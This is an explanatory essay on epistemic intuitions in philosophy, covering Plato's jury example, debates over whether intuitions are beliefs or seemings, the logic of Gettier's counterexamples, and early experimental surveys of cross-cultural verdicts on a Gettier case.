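# Epistemic intuitions and their role as evidence in philosophy

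## What an epistemic intuition is

An epistemic intuition is an immediate impression that somebody does or does not know something, or that a belief is or is not justified or rational. Philosophers who study knowledge use these impressions to test their theories. In the method of cases, they tell a short story, ask whether the person in it knows something, and compare the answer with what the theory implies. The practice is at least as old as Plato, but it became a subject of study after 1963, when Edmund Gettier published two stories that turned most epistemologists against the standard definition of knowledge. Since then philosophers and psychologists have argued about what these impressions are, who shares them and whether they can be trusted.

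### The jury

An early example comes from Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921), a dialogue about the nature of knowledge. Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is simply true opinion. Socrates answers by pointing to the law courts, where a water-clock limits how long lawyers can speak and the jurors did not see the robbery or assault in dispute. Nobody could teach the jurors what happened in so short a time, but a skilled speaker can persuade them, sometimes of the truth. Socrates suggests that jurors persuaded of the truth have a true opinion but have judged without knowledge. Theaetetus agrees and gives up his definition.

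Nagel (2007), in *Epistemic Intuitions*, retells the jury story from Plato's *Theaetetus* with a single lawyer who has an innocent client, thin evidence and no neutral eyewitnesses, and decides to charm the jury. Anyone who finds it natural to say that these jurors do not know the man is innocent shares Theaetetus's intuition. On Nagel's account, an epistemic intuition is a response to a description that leaves open whether the person knows. Her version is therefore a fairer test than Plato's, in which Socrates includes the words "without knowledge" in his question.

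Explaining why the jurors lack knowledge is much harder than judging that they lack it. Socrates gives two reasons: the lawyers persuaded the jurors instead of teaching them, and the jurors were not eyewitnesses. The classicist Myles Burnyeat thought these reasons clashed, because the complaint about the water-clock suggests that a longer trial could have produced knowledge, while the remark about eyewitnesses suggests that no trial could. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, replies that Socrates restricts the eyewitness requirement to certain facts, and that the jurors lack a true belief gained through their own abilities rather than the orator's. Both agree that the jurors do not know. That verdict came without an explanation, as epistemic intuitions typically do.

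Nagel compares intuitions with visual appearances, which brings out their immediacy and their independence from the theory one openly holds. It may take effort to follow the story, but once a reader has followed it, the verdict does not feel like the product of guessing or calculation. If Theaetetus had applied his own definition to the jurors, he would have concluded that they know. His verdict must therefore have had some other source, which is why it could count against the definition. It is uncertain how far this independence goes. Nagel reports that professional linguists acquire intuitions about grammar that lean towards their own theories, and that they have to check these against outsiders' intuitions. The same may be true of epistemologists.

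The last feature of an intuition is that it can be wrong. In Rudolf Carnap's example, a room seems warmer to someone coming in from a snowstorm than to someone coming out of a sauna, and people have learned to trust the thermometer instead. Many epistemologists therefore treat an intuition as evidence but accept that a good theory, or a discovery about the conditions in which the intuition arose, may overturn it.

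General claims can strike people in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives the example of the principle that nobody who is fully rational believes a proposition and its negation at once, which seems true to most people as soon as they consider it. Epistemologists likewise speak of an intuition that knowledge entails belief. Nagel uses the term only for verdicts on particular cases. According to Bealer's *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), philosophers in practice give the most weight to intuitions about concrete cases and far less to those about theoretical principles.

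### Knowledge, justification and defeat

The jury story prompts an intuition about knowledge. Other stories prompt intuitions about whether a belief is justified or rational. A belief can be justified or rational without being knowledge. For example, a juror who listened carefully to an honest-sounding speech might be reasonable in believing what he heard and still not know it.

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable or well supported, as opposed to merely true. Suppose a woman steps on her bathroom scales, sees a reading of 70 kilograms and concludes that this is her weight. Her belief is justified even if the scales happen to be wrong. Her justification is prima facie, meaning that it stands unless something defeats it. If her husband mentions that he dropped the scales that morning, she acquires a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief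 would otherwise have. She may still weigh 70 kilograms, but she has lost her reason for being confident of it.

Now imagine a neighbour with scales of the same make, which have jammed at 70 without any outward sign. She too steps on them, reads 70 and believes it. Internalism is the view that justification depends only on what is within the thinker's mind or awareness. Since both women are aware of the same things, an internalist will call them equally justified. Externalism is the view that justification or knowledge depends partly on facts outside the thinker's awareness, such as whether her scales are jammed. Reliabilism is an externalist view on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Reading working scales tends to yield true beliefs and reading jammed ones does not, so a reliabilist can say that only the first woman's belief is justified.

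### Beliefs, dispositions or seemings

Philosophers agree far more about which states to call intuitions than about what kind of state they are. The simplest proposal is that they are beliefs, which avoids positing a new kind of mental state. The metaphysician David Lewis wrote in 1983 that our intuitions are "simply opinions", some commonsensical and some sophisticated, some firmly held and some less so. Taken as a definition, this means that having the intuition that *p* is the same as believing that *p*.

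Defining intuitions simply as beliefs is much too broad. A man who believes that he is hungry, or that someone in the next room is talking, does not have an intuition to that effect. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore count only beliefs that a person forms without consciously inferring them from other beliefs. That still includes beliefs based on perception or memory. Kirk Ludwig excludes these by counting only beliefs that a person forms solely out of competence with the concepts involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two difficulties with his definition. If competence alone produces the belief, intuitions may turn out to be infallible. And since people cannot observe the causes of their own beliefs, it is hard to see how anyone could tell directly that he was having an intuition.

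Every version of the belief account also faces the same counterexample, which comes from set theory. The naive comprehension axiom is the principle that for any condition whatever there is a set containing all and only the things that meet it: a set of the even numbers, a set of the red things, and so on. Almost everyone who first meets the axiom finds it obvious, and it is false. Take the condition of not being a member of itself, and let *R* be the set of all things that meet it:

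*R* = {*x* : *x* is not a member of *x*}

If *R* is a member of itself, it fails the condition and so is not a member. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition and so is one. Either way there is a contradiction, so there is no such set. Bealer knows this and does not believe the axiom, but he reports that it still seems true to him. He compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. A person who has measured the lines no longer believes that one is longer, but it still looks longer.

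Hunt, in *Intuitions Might Not Be Sui Generis*, doubts that this separates intuition from belief in general. He notes that some intuitions fade under argument, as when a committed utilitarian no longer feels that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Some beliefs, such as a smoker's optimistic beliefs about smoking, survive any amount of evidence. And people can hold contradictory beliefs, so someone who still feels drawn to the axiom might just have a stubborn belief in it alongside the belief that it is false. The fading intuitions do little to help the belief account, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Appealing to contradictory beliefs would save the account, but only if set theorists believe an axiom they can refute in two lines.

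A milder view still explains intuitions in terms of belief but does not identify them with beliefs. Peter van Inwagen suggested in 1997 that some intuitions may be tendencies that make certain beliefs "attractive to us" without leading us to accept them. On this account, to have the intuition that *p* is to be disposed to believe that *p*. This fits Bealer's attitude to the axiom, since he is still drawn to it but does not accept it. However, people are disposed to believe many things that they do not find intuitive. Someone may be disposed to believe that there is a dog behind them, for instance, because they would believe it if they turned round and saw the dog. Ernest Sosa's version (1998) excludes such cases by requiring that the disposition rest merely on understanding the proposition, since understanding the claim about the dog is not enough to make anyone believe it.

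Bealer objects to accounts like Sosa's because dispositions persist, while intuitions occur at particular times. As he writes his paper, he is inclined to believe countless things about numbers but has no intuitions about them, because he is thinking about the paper. He also imagines someone altering a person's brain so that the person feels a spontaneous inclination to believe that gold has atomic number 79. The person would have the inclination but would not intuit this fact, which chemists had to discover.

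Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, uses two examples to separate intuitions from felt inclinations to believe. Dr Jones has read decisive evidence against his theory of how the Rocky Mountain locust died out. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he wants it to be true and still feels inclined to believe it, so he has an inclination without an intuition. Professor Smith is a physicalist who holds that zombies, beings physically identical to us but without consciousness, are impossible. She has the intuition that there could be such beings, but she is so sure of her theory that she feels no inclination to believe it. Jones's case is easier to accept, but Sosa's restriction to understanding already rules out his inclination as an intuition. The argument therefore depends on Smith's case, and Bengson admits that some people find it awkward to say that something strikes them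 as possible though they feel no inclination to believe it.

Bealer holds that an intuition is a seeming, a conscious episode in which a proposition strikes one as true, whether or not one believes it. He thinks intuitions cannot be reduced to anything more familiar. Michael Huemer holds a similar view. Bealer's example is one of de Morgan's laws, which connect "and", "or" and "not": if *P* or *Q* is true, then *P* and *Q* are not both false. At first this may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's thought it just seems true. A hunch about which hand holds a coin is not an experience of this kind, and it vanishes when the hand opens. Nor is recalling that 25 squared is 625, which most people learned from a table or a calculation.

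Bealer adds that in the intuitions that matter to philosophy, the proposition seems necessary. People expect a house to fall if someone digs away its foundations, but it does not seem to them that it *must* fall, and they can conceive of its staying put or even rising. Physicists call this physical intuition. When someone considers that if *P* is true then not-*P* is false, it seems that things could not be otherwise. Bealer draws the distinction because philosophers who ask about knowledge are asking what it has to be, rather than what it happens to be in Athens. The intuition about the jury helps answer that question only if it extends to every possible juror in the same position. Bealer leaves open exactly how to analyse the appearance of necessity. If it must seem to the person that *necessarily* *p*, then the person needs a concept of necessity, which a beginner may lack. Theaetetus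 could surely see that the jurors lacked knowledge without thinking about necessity. To avoid this problem, Joel Pust counts the state as a rational intuition provided that the proposition would seem necessary to the person if he considered the matter.

Other defenders of seemings have tried to say more about what having an intuition is like. Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, starts from perception. Someone who looks at his car and sees that it is red also seems to see what makes this true, its redness. If he sees from the speedometer that he is going 60 miles an hour, he sees only a sign of his speed. Chudnoff says that the first experience has presentational phenomenology with respect to what it represents, meaning that it seems to the person that *p* and he seems to be aware of an item that makes *p* true. He argues that every intuition has this feature with respect to at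 least part of its content. In his example, Albert wonders whether every diameter of a circle is a line of symmetry. He imagines a circle, draws diameters across it, and folds it along them. Suddenly his thoughts fit together, and he seems to grasp the truth *in* the nature of circles.

Bengson's account is of the same kind. He classes intuitions, along with perceptual experiences, as presentations. A belief merely represents the world as being a certain way, while a presentation also makes it seem that way to the person. In a later chapter, *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, he adds that such states arise involuntarily, can be clear or hazy, and incline a person to believe their content without guaranteeing that it is true.

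This account fits Albert's circle better than Plato's jury. It is easy to say what Albert seems to be aware of, but harder to say what item a reader seems to be aware of when it strikes her that the jurors do not know. Chudnoff allows that the awareness can be obscure, like a glimpse of a friend across a smoky club, and gives the intuition that one ought not to lie as an example. That may be right, but then the feature that was supposed to identify intuitions is hard to find in the ones that concern epistemologists most.

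### Williamson's denial

The philosopher Timothy Williamson has looked for intellectual seemings in himself and found none. He granted in 2007 that geometrical intuition can resemble perception. But when he considers a Gettier case, a story in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, he finds "no intellectual seeming beyond my conscious inclination to believe" that the person does not know. He also finds only an inclination to believe naive comprehension, which he resists because he knows better.

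He also argued from ordinary usage. Philosophers call it highly counterintuitive to deny that there are mountains. But people learn that there are mountains by looking, and no defender of special intellectual seemings counts this as the content of one. He concluded that "intuition" in philosophy must cover a wider class of beliefs and inclinations. Bengson answers that a claim can be counterintuitive without contradicting anything anyone has intuited, much as someone may find it intuitive that the light switch is beside the door without ever having had an intuition about it. This seems a fair reply, but it doesn't address the introspective report.

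Chudnoff's first reply to that report is a dilemma. Suppose that Bealer, contrary to what he says, has a suppressed inclination to believe the axiom. If the inclination is unconscious, it cannot be his intuition, which is conscious. If it is conscious, Bealer ought to be able to notice it, and Williamson needs to explain why he does not. Chudnoff knows what it is like to be torn over whether the Senate will pass a decent health care bill, and he does not feel torn in that way when he considers a false axiom that still strikes him as true.

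Chudnoff also replies that Williamson may be looking for the wrong thing, an extra item in the stream of consciousness, separate from his thoughts and imaginings. On Chudnoff's view, an intuition consists of those thoughts and imaginings when they are suitably organised, just as hearing a melody consists of hearing its notes in a certain order. A listener who looked for the melody apart from the notes would not find it. The analogy explains how someone could have an intuition and miss it, but it does not show that anyone has one. A sceptic can reply that thoughts organised in this way result only in an inclination to believe.

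Williamson has since extended the attack to visual seemings. In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi* he denies that he can find any that are prior to a disposition to believe. When it looks to him as though a car is coming, vision disposes him to believe that a car is coming, and if he suspects a trick and holds back, "a resisted disposition is still a disposition". He accepts that the Müller-Lyer lines show that an appearance can survive the loss of a belief, but he sees no experiment that shows it can survive the loss of the disposition to believe. There is evidence that the illusion itself weakens with certain cues and perhaps with habituation. A parrot called Alex, trained to say which of two coloured lines was bigger, may have lost it after repeated exposure. If the appearance and the disposition fade together, the illusion gives no reason to think them distinct.

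Paul Boghossian, Williamson's opponent in that paper, offers an argument as well as introspection. People who judge that it is wrong to hurt someone for their own amusement do not feel that they are guessing. So, he argues, they must have a reason they are conscious of, and often the only candidate is that the proposition seems true to them. Williamson replies that the judgement does not feel like guessing because it feels like *knowing*. A person with that feeling looks for no further reason, and certainly not for one about his own state of mind. Williamson also suggests that when a proposition goes on tempting people who know it is false, the temptation comes from an imperfect mental shortcut.

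Nimtz (2010) proposes that to have the intuition that *p* is either to believe *p* or to be inclined to believe it. This allows for intuitions in favor of axioms we disbelieve, without adding a new kind of mental state. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen, in *Interpreting Intuitions*, go further and hold that many responses to thought experiments have no conscious propositional content. They liken these responses to hunches, murky feelings and twinges. On this view, putting an intuition into words would be a separate step from having it.

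The set-theoretic example is, on balance, enough to reject the view that intuitions are just beliefs. The evidence for choosing between inclinations and seemings is mostly what a few philosophers report about themselves, and their reports differ. The choice makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether a definition of knowledge agrees with the common verdict on the jury case, but it matters a great deal to an internalist such as Boghossian, who holds that the seeming is the thinker's reason for the belief. If the seeming were already a belief, or a disposition to believe, with the same content, the belief would in effect be supporting itself. A reliabilist can accept any of the three views, because reliabilism asks only how often the process behind an intuition leads to the truth.

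## Gettier's job applicant: how a verdict on a story counts against a theory

Philosophers who disagree about what an intuition is still use intuitions in much the same way, to test a theory against a story. The standard example comes from Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, a paper less than three pages long. Its target is the justified-true-belief theory, on which a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

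- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier took this wording to cover two well-known definitions of the time. Where the theory requires justification, Roderick Chisholm required "adequate evidence" and A. J. Ayer required "the right to be sure". Requiring justification excludes lucky guesses. Someone who backs a horse because he likes its name may correctly believe that it will win, but he does not know that it will. The phrase "if and only if" means that everyone who has knowledge meets all the conditions, and that everyone who meets them all has knowledge. Gettier attacked only the second claim.

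### The ten coins

Gettier began with two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if someone is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q as a result, then he is justified in believing Q.

In the story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job is someone with ten coins in his pocket. But the company is going to choose Smith, who also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it.

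Smith's conclusion is true, because he will get the job and he has ten coins in his pocket. He believes it, and his belief is justified because he deduced it from a premise for which he had strong evidence, even though the premise was false. The theory therefore implies that Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But it seems plain that he does not know this, since he counted the coins in another man's pocket. If this verdict is correct, someone can meet all the theory's conditions without having knowledge, and the theory is false.

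Gettier's other story works the same way. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has always owned one and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones's Ford turns out to be rented, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Again Smith has a justified true belief but seems not to know.

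Tapsell (2014), in *Models of Philosophical Thought Experimentation*, quotes Williamson's observation that analytic epistemologists accepted the refutation almost overnight, although Gettier had published nothing before and few philosophers had heard of him. A few philosophers, such as Stephen Hetherington and Brian Weatherson, have since defended the theory despite the intuition, but most have tried to find what else knowledge requires.

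### Why an imaginary man can refute a theory

Nobody refutes the claim that all ravens are black by imagining a white one. Gettier's story can refute the theory because the theory is about what knowledge is, and so has consequences for every possible case. Write K(*x*, *p*) for "*x* knows that *p*" and J(*x*, *p*) for "*x* has a justified true belief that *p*". Let □ mean "necessarily", ◇ "possibly", ∀ "for every" and ∃ "there is". The theory then implies:

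□∀*x*∀*p* (K(*x*, *p*) ↔ J(*x*, *p*))

One possible case of justified true belief without knowledge would contradict this. It is surprisingly hard to explain how the verdict on Smith shows that such a case is possible. We cannot take the verdict literally, as a report about a particular man, because readers know that Smith does not exist.

A simple proposal is that the verdict is really a general claim about anyone in Smith's position. Let G(*x*, *p*) mean that *x* stands to *p* as Smith, in Gettier's text, stands to the proposition about the ten coins. The argument is then:

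1. ◇∃*x*∃*p* G(*x*, *p*)
2. □∀*x*∀*p* (G(*x*, *p*) → (J(*x*, *p*) & ¬K(*x*, *p*)))
3. Therefore ◇∃*x*∃*p* (J(*x*, *p*) & ¬K(*x*, *p*))

The first premise is that someone could be in Smith's position. The second is that, necessarily, anyone in that position has a justified true belief without knowledge. The conclusion is that someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge. The argument is valid, and it fits the traditional idea that intuitions reveal necessary truths.

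Williamson pointed out that the necessity claim is almost certainly false, because a short text leaves many details open. Suppose Smith has good reason to think that the president is a habitual liar. Gettier's text doesn't rule this out, and it would defeat Smith's justification. Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, adds that a reader can fill out such a story so that Smith does know. Suppose a trustworthy clerk, who has seen the contract and the contents of Smith's pockets, has told Smith, without naming anyone, that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith then knows this from the clerk, whatever he also deduces about Jones.

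A reader who hears about the clerk doesn't take back her verdict. She says that the story was obviously not meant that way. Malmgren infers that the reader never believed the necessity claim, since anyone who did would have to admit a mistake. A more careful author could add sentences to exclude the clerk and the lying president, and might produce an airtight story. But *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction* (Ichikawa and Jarvis 2007) replies that the stories philosophers actually tell work perfectly well without being airtight. It also doesn't help to restrict the claim to the "intended" version of the story without saying which version that is. If the intended version is simply the one in which nothing defeats Smith's justification and he does not know, then the claim is trivial and can be learned without a story.

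### Would, must or could

Williamson (2005) replaced the necessity claim with a counterfactual, a claim about what would be the case. He claimed that if someone were to stand to a proposition as Smith does in the story, that person would have a justified true belief without knowledge. A counterfactual can be true despite odd exceptions. This glass would break if I dropped it on the stone floor, even though somebody could conceivably catch it. In the same way, the clerk doesn't make Williamson's counterfactual false as long as he is only a remote possibility. The proposal is part of Williamson's wider view that people judge imaginary cases with the same ability they use to answer everyday questions about what would happen if something else did.

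Williamson's analysis has a problem if the odd possibility is real. Malmgren imagines discovering that her own uncle Smith fits the description of a Gettier case exactly, but has good reason to distrust his eyes and his memory. His belief is not justified, so it is not true that anyone who fitted the description would have a justified true belief without knowledge. On Williamson's analysis, this makes the verdict on the imaginary Smith false. Ichikawa and Jarvis apply the problem to students who have just heard such a story from their professor. If somebody somewhere fits the text in the wrong way, the students have deduced a true conclusion, that knowledge is not justified true belief, from a false premise. They are then in a Gettier case themselves, and do not know that the theory is false.

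The complaint, as Williamson (2009) describes it in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, is that his analysis makes the thought experiment look more "accident-prone" than it is. He accepts that discovering uncle Smith would show the original verdict to be mistaken, and attributes any refusal to say so to the ordinary human reluctance to admit error. Malmgren finds this arbitrary, because Williamson relies on readers' sense of what a story means when he argues against the necessity claim but dismisses that sense when it counts against his own claim. She seems to be right, since whether a way of filling out the story is a perverse reading of it does not depend on whether it has actually happened.

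In *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Geddes tries to save the counterfactual by adding that someone in Smith's position would *normally* have a justified true belief without knowledge, so a single abnormal case does not falsify it. But the verdict still depends on what the world happens to be like, so Gettier's discovery about the nature of knowledge would rest partly on empirical facts. Traditional rationalists object to this, though Williamson does not.

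Ichikawa and Jarvis want to keep the necessity claim, and they do so by distinguishing a text from the story it conveys. More is true in a story than its sentences state. If a story has a student called Brian, it is true in the story that Brian has two eyes, though the author never mentions them. Likewise, it is true in Gettier's story that there is no helpful clerk. A reader who follows the story therefore has a whole situation in mind and can think of it as things being *like that*. Ichikawa and Jarvis then argue that things could be like that; that necessarily, if things are like that, someone has a justified true belief without knowledge; and that such a belief is therefore possible. The reader needs experience to know how stories work, but she also needs experience to learn English, and nobody thinks this makes a proof written in English an empirical argument.

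This proposal faces two difficulties. First, on David Lewis's theory, what is true in a story is what would be true if someone told it as known fact. Which situation a reader has in mind would then depend on contingent facts about her own world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* reports Williamson's objection that such facts could keep her from knowing the crucial premise, even if she had understood the text. Second, it is presumably also true in the story that Smith does not know. If that is part of how things are when they are "like that", the necessary premise is trivial, and the reader made the substantive judgment earlier, when she decided what was true in the story.

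Malmgren's own proposal is much weaker:

◇∃*x*∃*p* (G(*x*, *p*) & J(*x*, *p*) & ¬K(*x*, *p*))

It is *possible* for someone to be in Smith's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. The conclusion follows from this with no other premise. The clerk, the liar and the uncle are irrelevant, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim.

The weakness of the claim causes trouble when people disagree. Suppose a reader denies that Smith's belief is justified. If her verdict has the same form as Gettier's, she is saying only that someone *could* be in Smith's position without justification. Geddes points out that this is true, as the lying president shows, and that it is compatible with what Gettier said. Yet the reader thinks she is contradicting him. A similar problem arises for a single reader. Someone who judged that Smith does not know, but that he would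 know if he had two sons, would be badly confused, although the two possibility claims do not conflict. Malmgren thinks she can explain the confusion without making the verdict any stronger. Sgaravatti argues that Malmgren's own demand for generality requires a conditional in the argument, like the ones in Williamson's version and in Ichikawa and Jarvis's.

The possibility claim is enough to refute the justified-true-belief theory, and it is the hardest of these claims to deny. It is less convincing as an account of what a reader means by "Smith doesn't know". This matters for surveys of whether ordinary people share the verdict, because participants who answer that the person in the story knows surely disagree with those who answer that he doesn't.

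### An event in the mind or a fact about Smith

The word "intuition" can mean the intuiting, which is an event in someone's mind, or the intuited, which is the proposition that seems true to that person. What the evidence against the theory is depends on which is meant. When a reader, Anna, has the intuition that Smith does not know, the evidence could be that she has this impression or that Smith does not know.

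Williamson objects that the first answer turns philosophy into psychology. The theory is about knowledge, so if Anna starts from a fact about her own state of mind, she needs a further argument to reach a conclusion about what knowledge is, and that need helps the sceptic. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux, in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, likewise find it hard to see how looking into one's own mind could provide evidence about matters outside it. Williamson (2004) suggests that the psychological answer is nonetheless tempting because philosophers want evidence that no opponent can dispute. An opponent may deny that Smith lacks knowledge, but can hardly deny that Anna has the impression that he lacks it. Williamson advises giving up this ideal, since philosophers can always dispute one another's evidence.

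If the evidence is instead that Smith does not know, we can ask what entitles Anna to it, since she has not met Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines the two answers. On its account, Anna's intuition gives her prima facie justification for believing that Smith does not know, and she can then use that proposition as her premise against the theory. She need not put the intuition itself into the argument. If every argument had to start from a report of how things seem, she would need a further report for each step of her reasoning and would never reach a conclusion about knowledge. This answers Williamson's complaint about the form of philosophical arguments, but it does not settle whether a seeming can justify anything, which internalists and externalists dispute.

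In *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy*, Climenhaga (2018) defends the psychological answer but allows that the intuited proposition may also be evidence. He counts anything that raises a claim's probability as evidence for it. He applies this standard to his own thesis about philosophers, arguing that three facts about their behaviour are more likely if they use intuitions as evidence than if they do not. They tend to believe what they find intuitive. When they reject an intuition, they usually offer an error theory, an explanation of how people come to have a false impression. And they reject a theory more confidently when it faces several different kinds of counterexample.

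The tendency to believe what one finds intuitive is only weak evidence that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence, because anyone who identifies intuitions with beliefs would expect it anyway. The error theories are better evidence. *Is it right to use intuition as evidence?* (Oxford University Press, 2019), which summarizes Climenhaga's view for general readers, gives the example of an army medic who secretly kills one soldier and uses his organs to save five. A philosopher who thinks this was right may say that it seems wrong only because we confuse it with similar cases in which the killing would do more harm than good. Climenhaga asks why the philosopher would bother to explain the impression away if it had no weight to begin with. People also explain why their ancestors believed in witches, without treating that belief as evidence. But philosophers often feel that their case against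 an intuition is incomplete until they have explained it, and historians don't feel this about the case against witches.

### One verdict and many

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an intuition might contribute on Climenhaga's approach, and why several kinds of counterexample are worth more than many people's agreement about one. Let N be the proposition that Smith does not know, and let I be the fact that Anna has the intuition that he does not. Suppose that N starts with a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that a reader like Anna has this intuition with a probability of 0.74 if Smith really does not know, and of 0.26 if he does. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

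P(N | I) = P(I | N)P(N) / [P(I | N)P(N) + P(I | not-N)P(not-N)]

= (0.74 × 0.5) / (0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.5) = 0.74

Anna's verdict has raised the probability that Smith does not know from 0.5 to 0.74, so the probability that he knows is now 0.26. If Smith certainly has a justified true belief, the theory implies that he knows, so the theory's probability is also at most 0.26.

A second reader, Ben, has the same intuition. If his mistakes are unconnected with Anna's, the two verdicts are independent and their probabilities multiply. The probability that both readers have the intuition is then 0.74 × 0.74 if N is true and 0.26 × 0.26 if N is false, which raises the probability of N to 0.89. If ten independent readers agreed, N would be almost certain.

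But Anna and Ben probably learned to use the word "know" in much the same way. Suppose they share a single way of judging such stories, which yields "does not know" with a probability of 0.8 if that is the right answer and 0.2 if it is the wrong one. Each reader gives the answer it yields nine times out of ten, and the opposite answer the tenth time, through inattention. Anna's figures are then the same as before, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. But Ben's agreement with her now adds much less support than it would if their judgments were independent.

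| Readers who all have the intuition | Probability of N if they judge independently | Probability of N if they share a way of judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.80 |

If readers share a way of judging, the probability never goes above 0.8, even if a million of them agree. Ben's verdict helps rule out the possibility that Anna was not paying attention. After that, further readers only confirm what the shared way of judging produces and cannot show that it is correct.

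Intuitions about a different story can add more evidence, because a mistake about one story may not carry over to the other. In both of Gettier's stories Smith deduces something from a false belief, so someone might suspect that readers deny that he knows only because of the false belief. Tapsell tells a story without a deduction of this kind. An experienced wildlife spotter looks into an Australian paddock, sees what look exactly like kangaroos, and thinks that there are kangaroos in the paddock. He is looking at robots, but some real kangaroos are standing out of sight behind a rock. He does not seem to know that there are kangaroos in the paddock, which counts against the suspicion. Readers could still be making a broader mistake about all the stories, such as giving too much weight to luck. There is also a problem with the invented figures. Nobody can measure how often people have the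 intuition when the person in the story really does know, unless there is some other way of finding out whether he does.

### Did Gettier rely on an intuition?

Herok objects that Climenhaga's approach examines what philosophers privately find probable, which can differ from what they offer readers as evidence. William Lycan, for example, has written that he would not bet ten dollars on a doctrine he defends fiercely in print. Herok holds that philosophers use intuitions as evidence for the propositions intuited only if they publicly give a proposition's intuitiveness as a reason to accept it, and that they do not do this.

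In *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), Herman Cappelen argued that philosophers do not rely on intuitions as evidence. He examined how they use the word "intuitive" and concluded that it does not refer to a source of evidence. Max Deutsch reached a similar conclusion about the use of counterexamples. Both hold that in famous discussions of cases the support for the verdict comes from arguments, and that readers who remember only a story and a reaction have missed those arguments. Cappelen's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* remarks that it is not easy to say in advance what relying on an intuition as evidence would be.

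The word "intuition" does not occur in Gettier's paper. In the story of the coins, Gettier writes that it is "equally clear" that Smith does not know, and immediately gives a reason. Smith's belief is true because of the number of coins in his own pocket, but he does not know that number. He bases his belief on a count of the coins in the pocket of another man, whom he wrongly expects to get the job. Cappelen and Deutsch read this as an argument with the verdict as its conclusion.

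John Bengson replies that philosophers often express intuitions without using the word, and that "clear" is a natural way to do it. On this reading, Gettier reports how the case strikes him and then explains why Smith does not know. The other story supports Bengson, because there Gettier describes the rented car and the coincidence about Barcelona, states that Smith does not know under these conditions, and gives no further reason. A defender of Cappelen could say that the coincidence is the reason and that Gettier had no need to repeat it. But then the argument needs a general premise, perhaps that nobody knows something he is right about only by coincidence, which Gettier neither states nor defends.

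The later history of the case also counts against Cappelen and Deutsch's view. Epistemologists have disagreed for sixty years about what is wrong with Smith's belief, but most of them have always been confident that it isn't knowledge. If their confidence had rested on Gettier's explanation, it should have weakened when they found fault with that explanation.

Bengson and Michael Devitt add that a philosopher who argues for a verdict may also rely on an intuition, just as someone who sees that a picture is crooked may also check it with a spirit level. Gettier could have found it intuitive that Smith does not know, taken that as prima facie justification, and added a reason for anyone who still had doubts. The evidence for a verdict can therefore include both an intuition and an argument, although this does not show that any particular philosopher relied on an intuition.

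According to Conte, much reasoning about cases is inference to the best explanation, in which a philosopher accepts the theory that best explains the contents of intuitions. These contents would include that Smith does not know and that someone who reads a working clock does know the time. The justified-true-belief theory explains the clock case but wrongly implies that Smith knows. On this account, it is unsurprising that Gettier's paper contains few remarks about intuitions, since scientists also write more about instrument readings than about the experience of taking them.

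Cappelen and Deutsch have a stronger case about the other half of Gettier's verdict, that Smith's belief is justified. Gettier calls this clear too, but he supports it with two earlier assumptions, that a justified belief can be false and that a belief deduced from a justified one is also justified. Anyone who rejects the second assumption can agree that Smith does not know and still keep the theory, by denying that he was justified in believing that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket.

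## Jill's car: whether verdicts about knowledge differ between cultures

Most epistemologists share Gettier's verdict on Smith. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked whether people of other backgrounds share such verdicts. Their paper, *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, was an early work of experimental philosophy, in which researchers ask samples of ordinary people about philosophers' stories. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave students at Rutgers University in New Jersey a story about a woman called Jill and her car.

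Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so her friend Bob thinks that she drives an American car. Bob does not know that someone recently stole the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. In this Gettier case, Bob has good evidence for his belief, but he is right only because Jill happened to buy another American car. The participants had to choose whether Bob "Really Knows" that Jill drives an American car or "Only Believes" it.

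Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, gives the results, which amount to these:

| Participants | "Really Knows" | "Only Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 26% | 74% |
| East Asian | 57% | 43% |
| South Asian | 61% | 39% |

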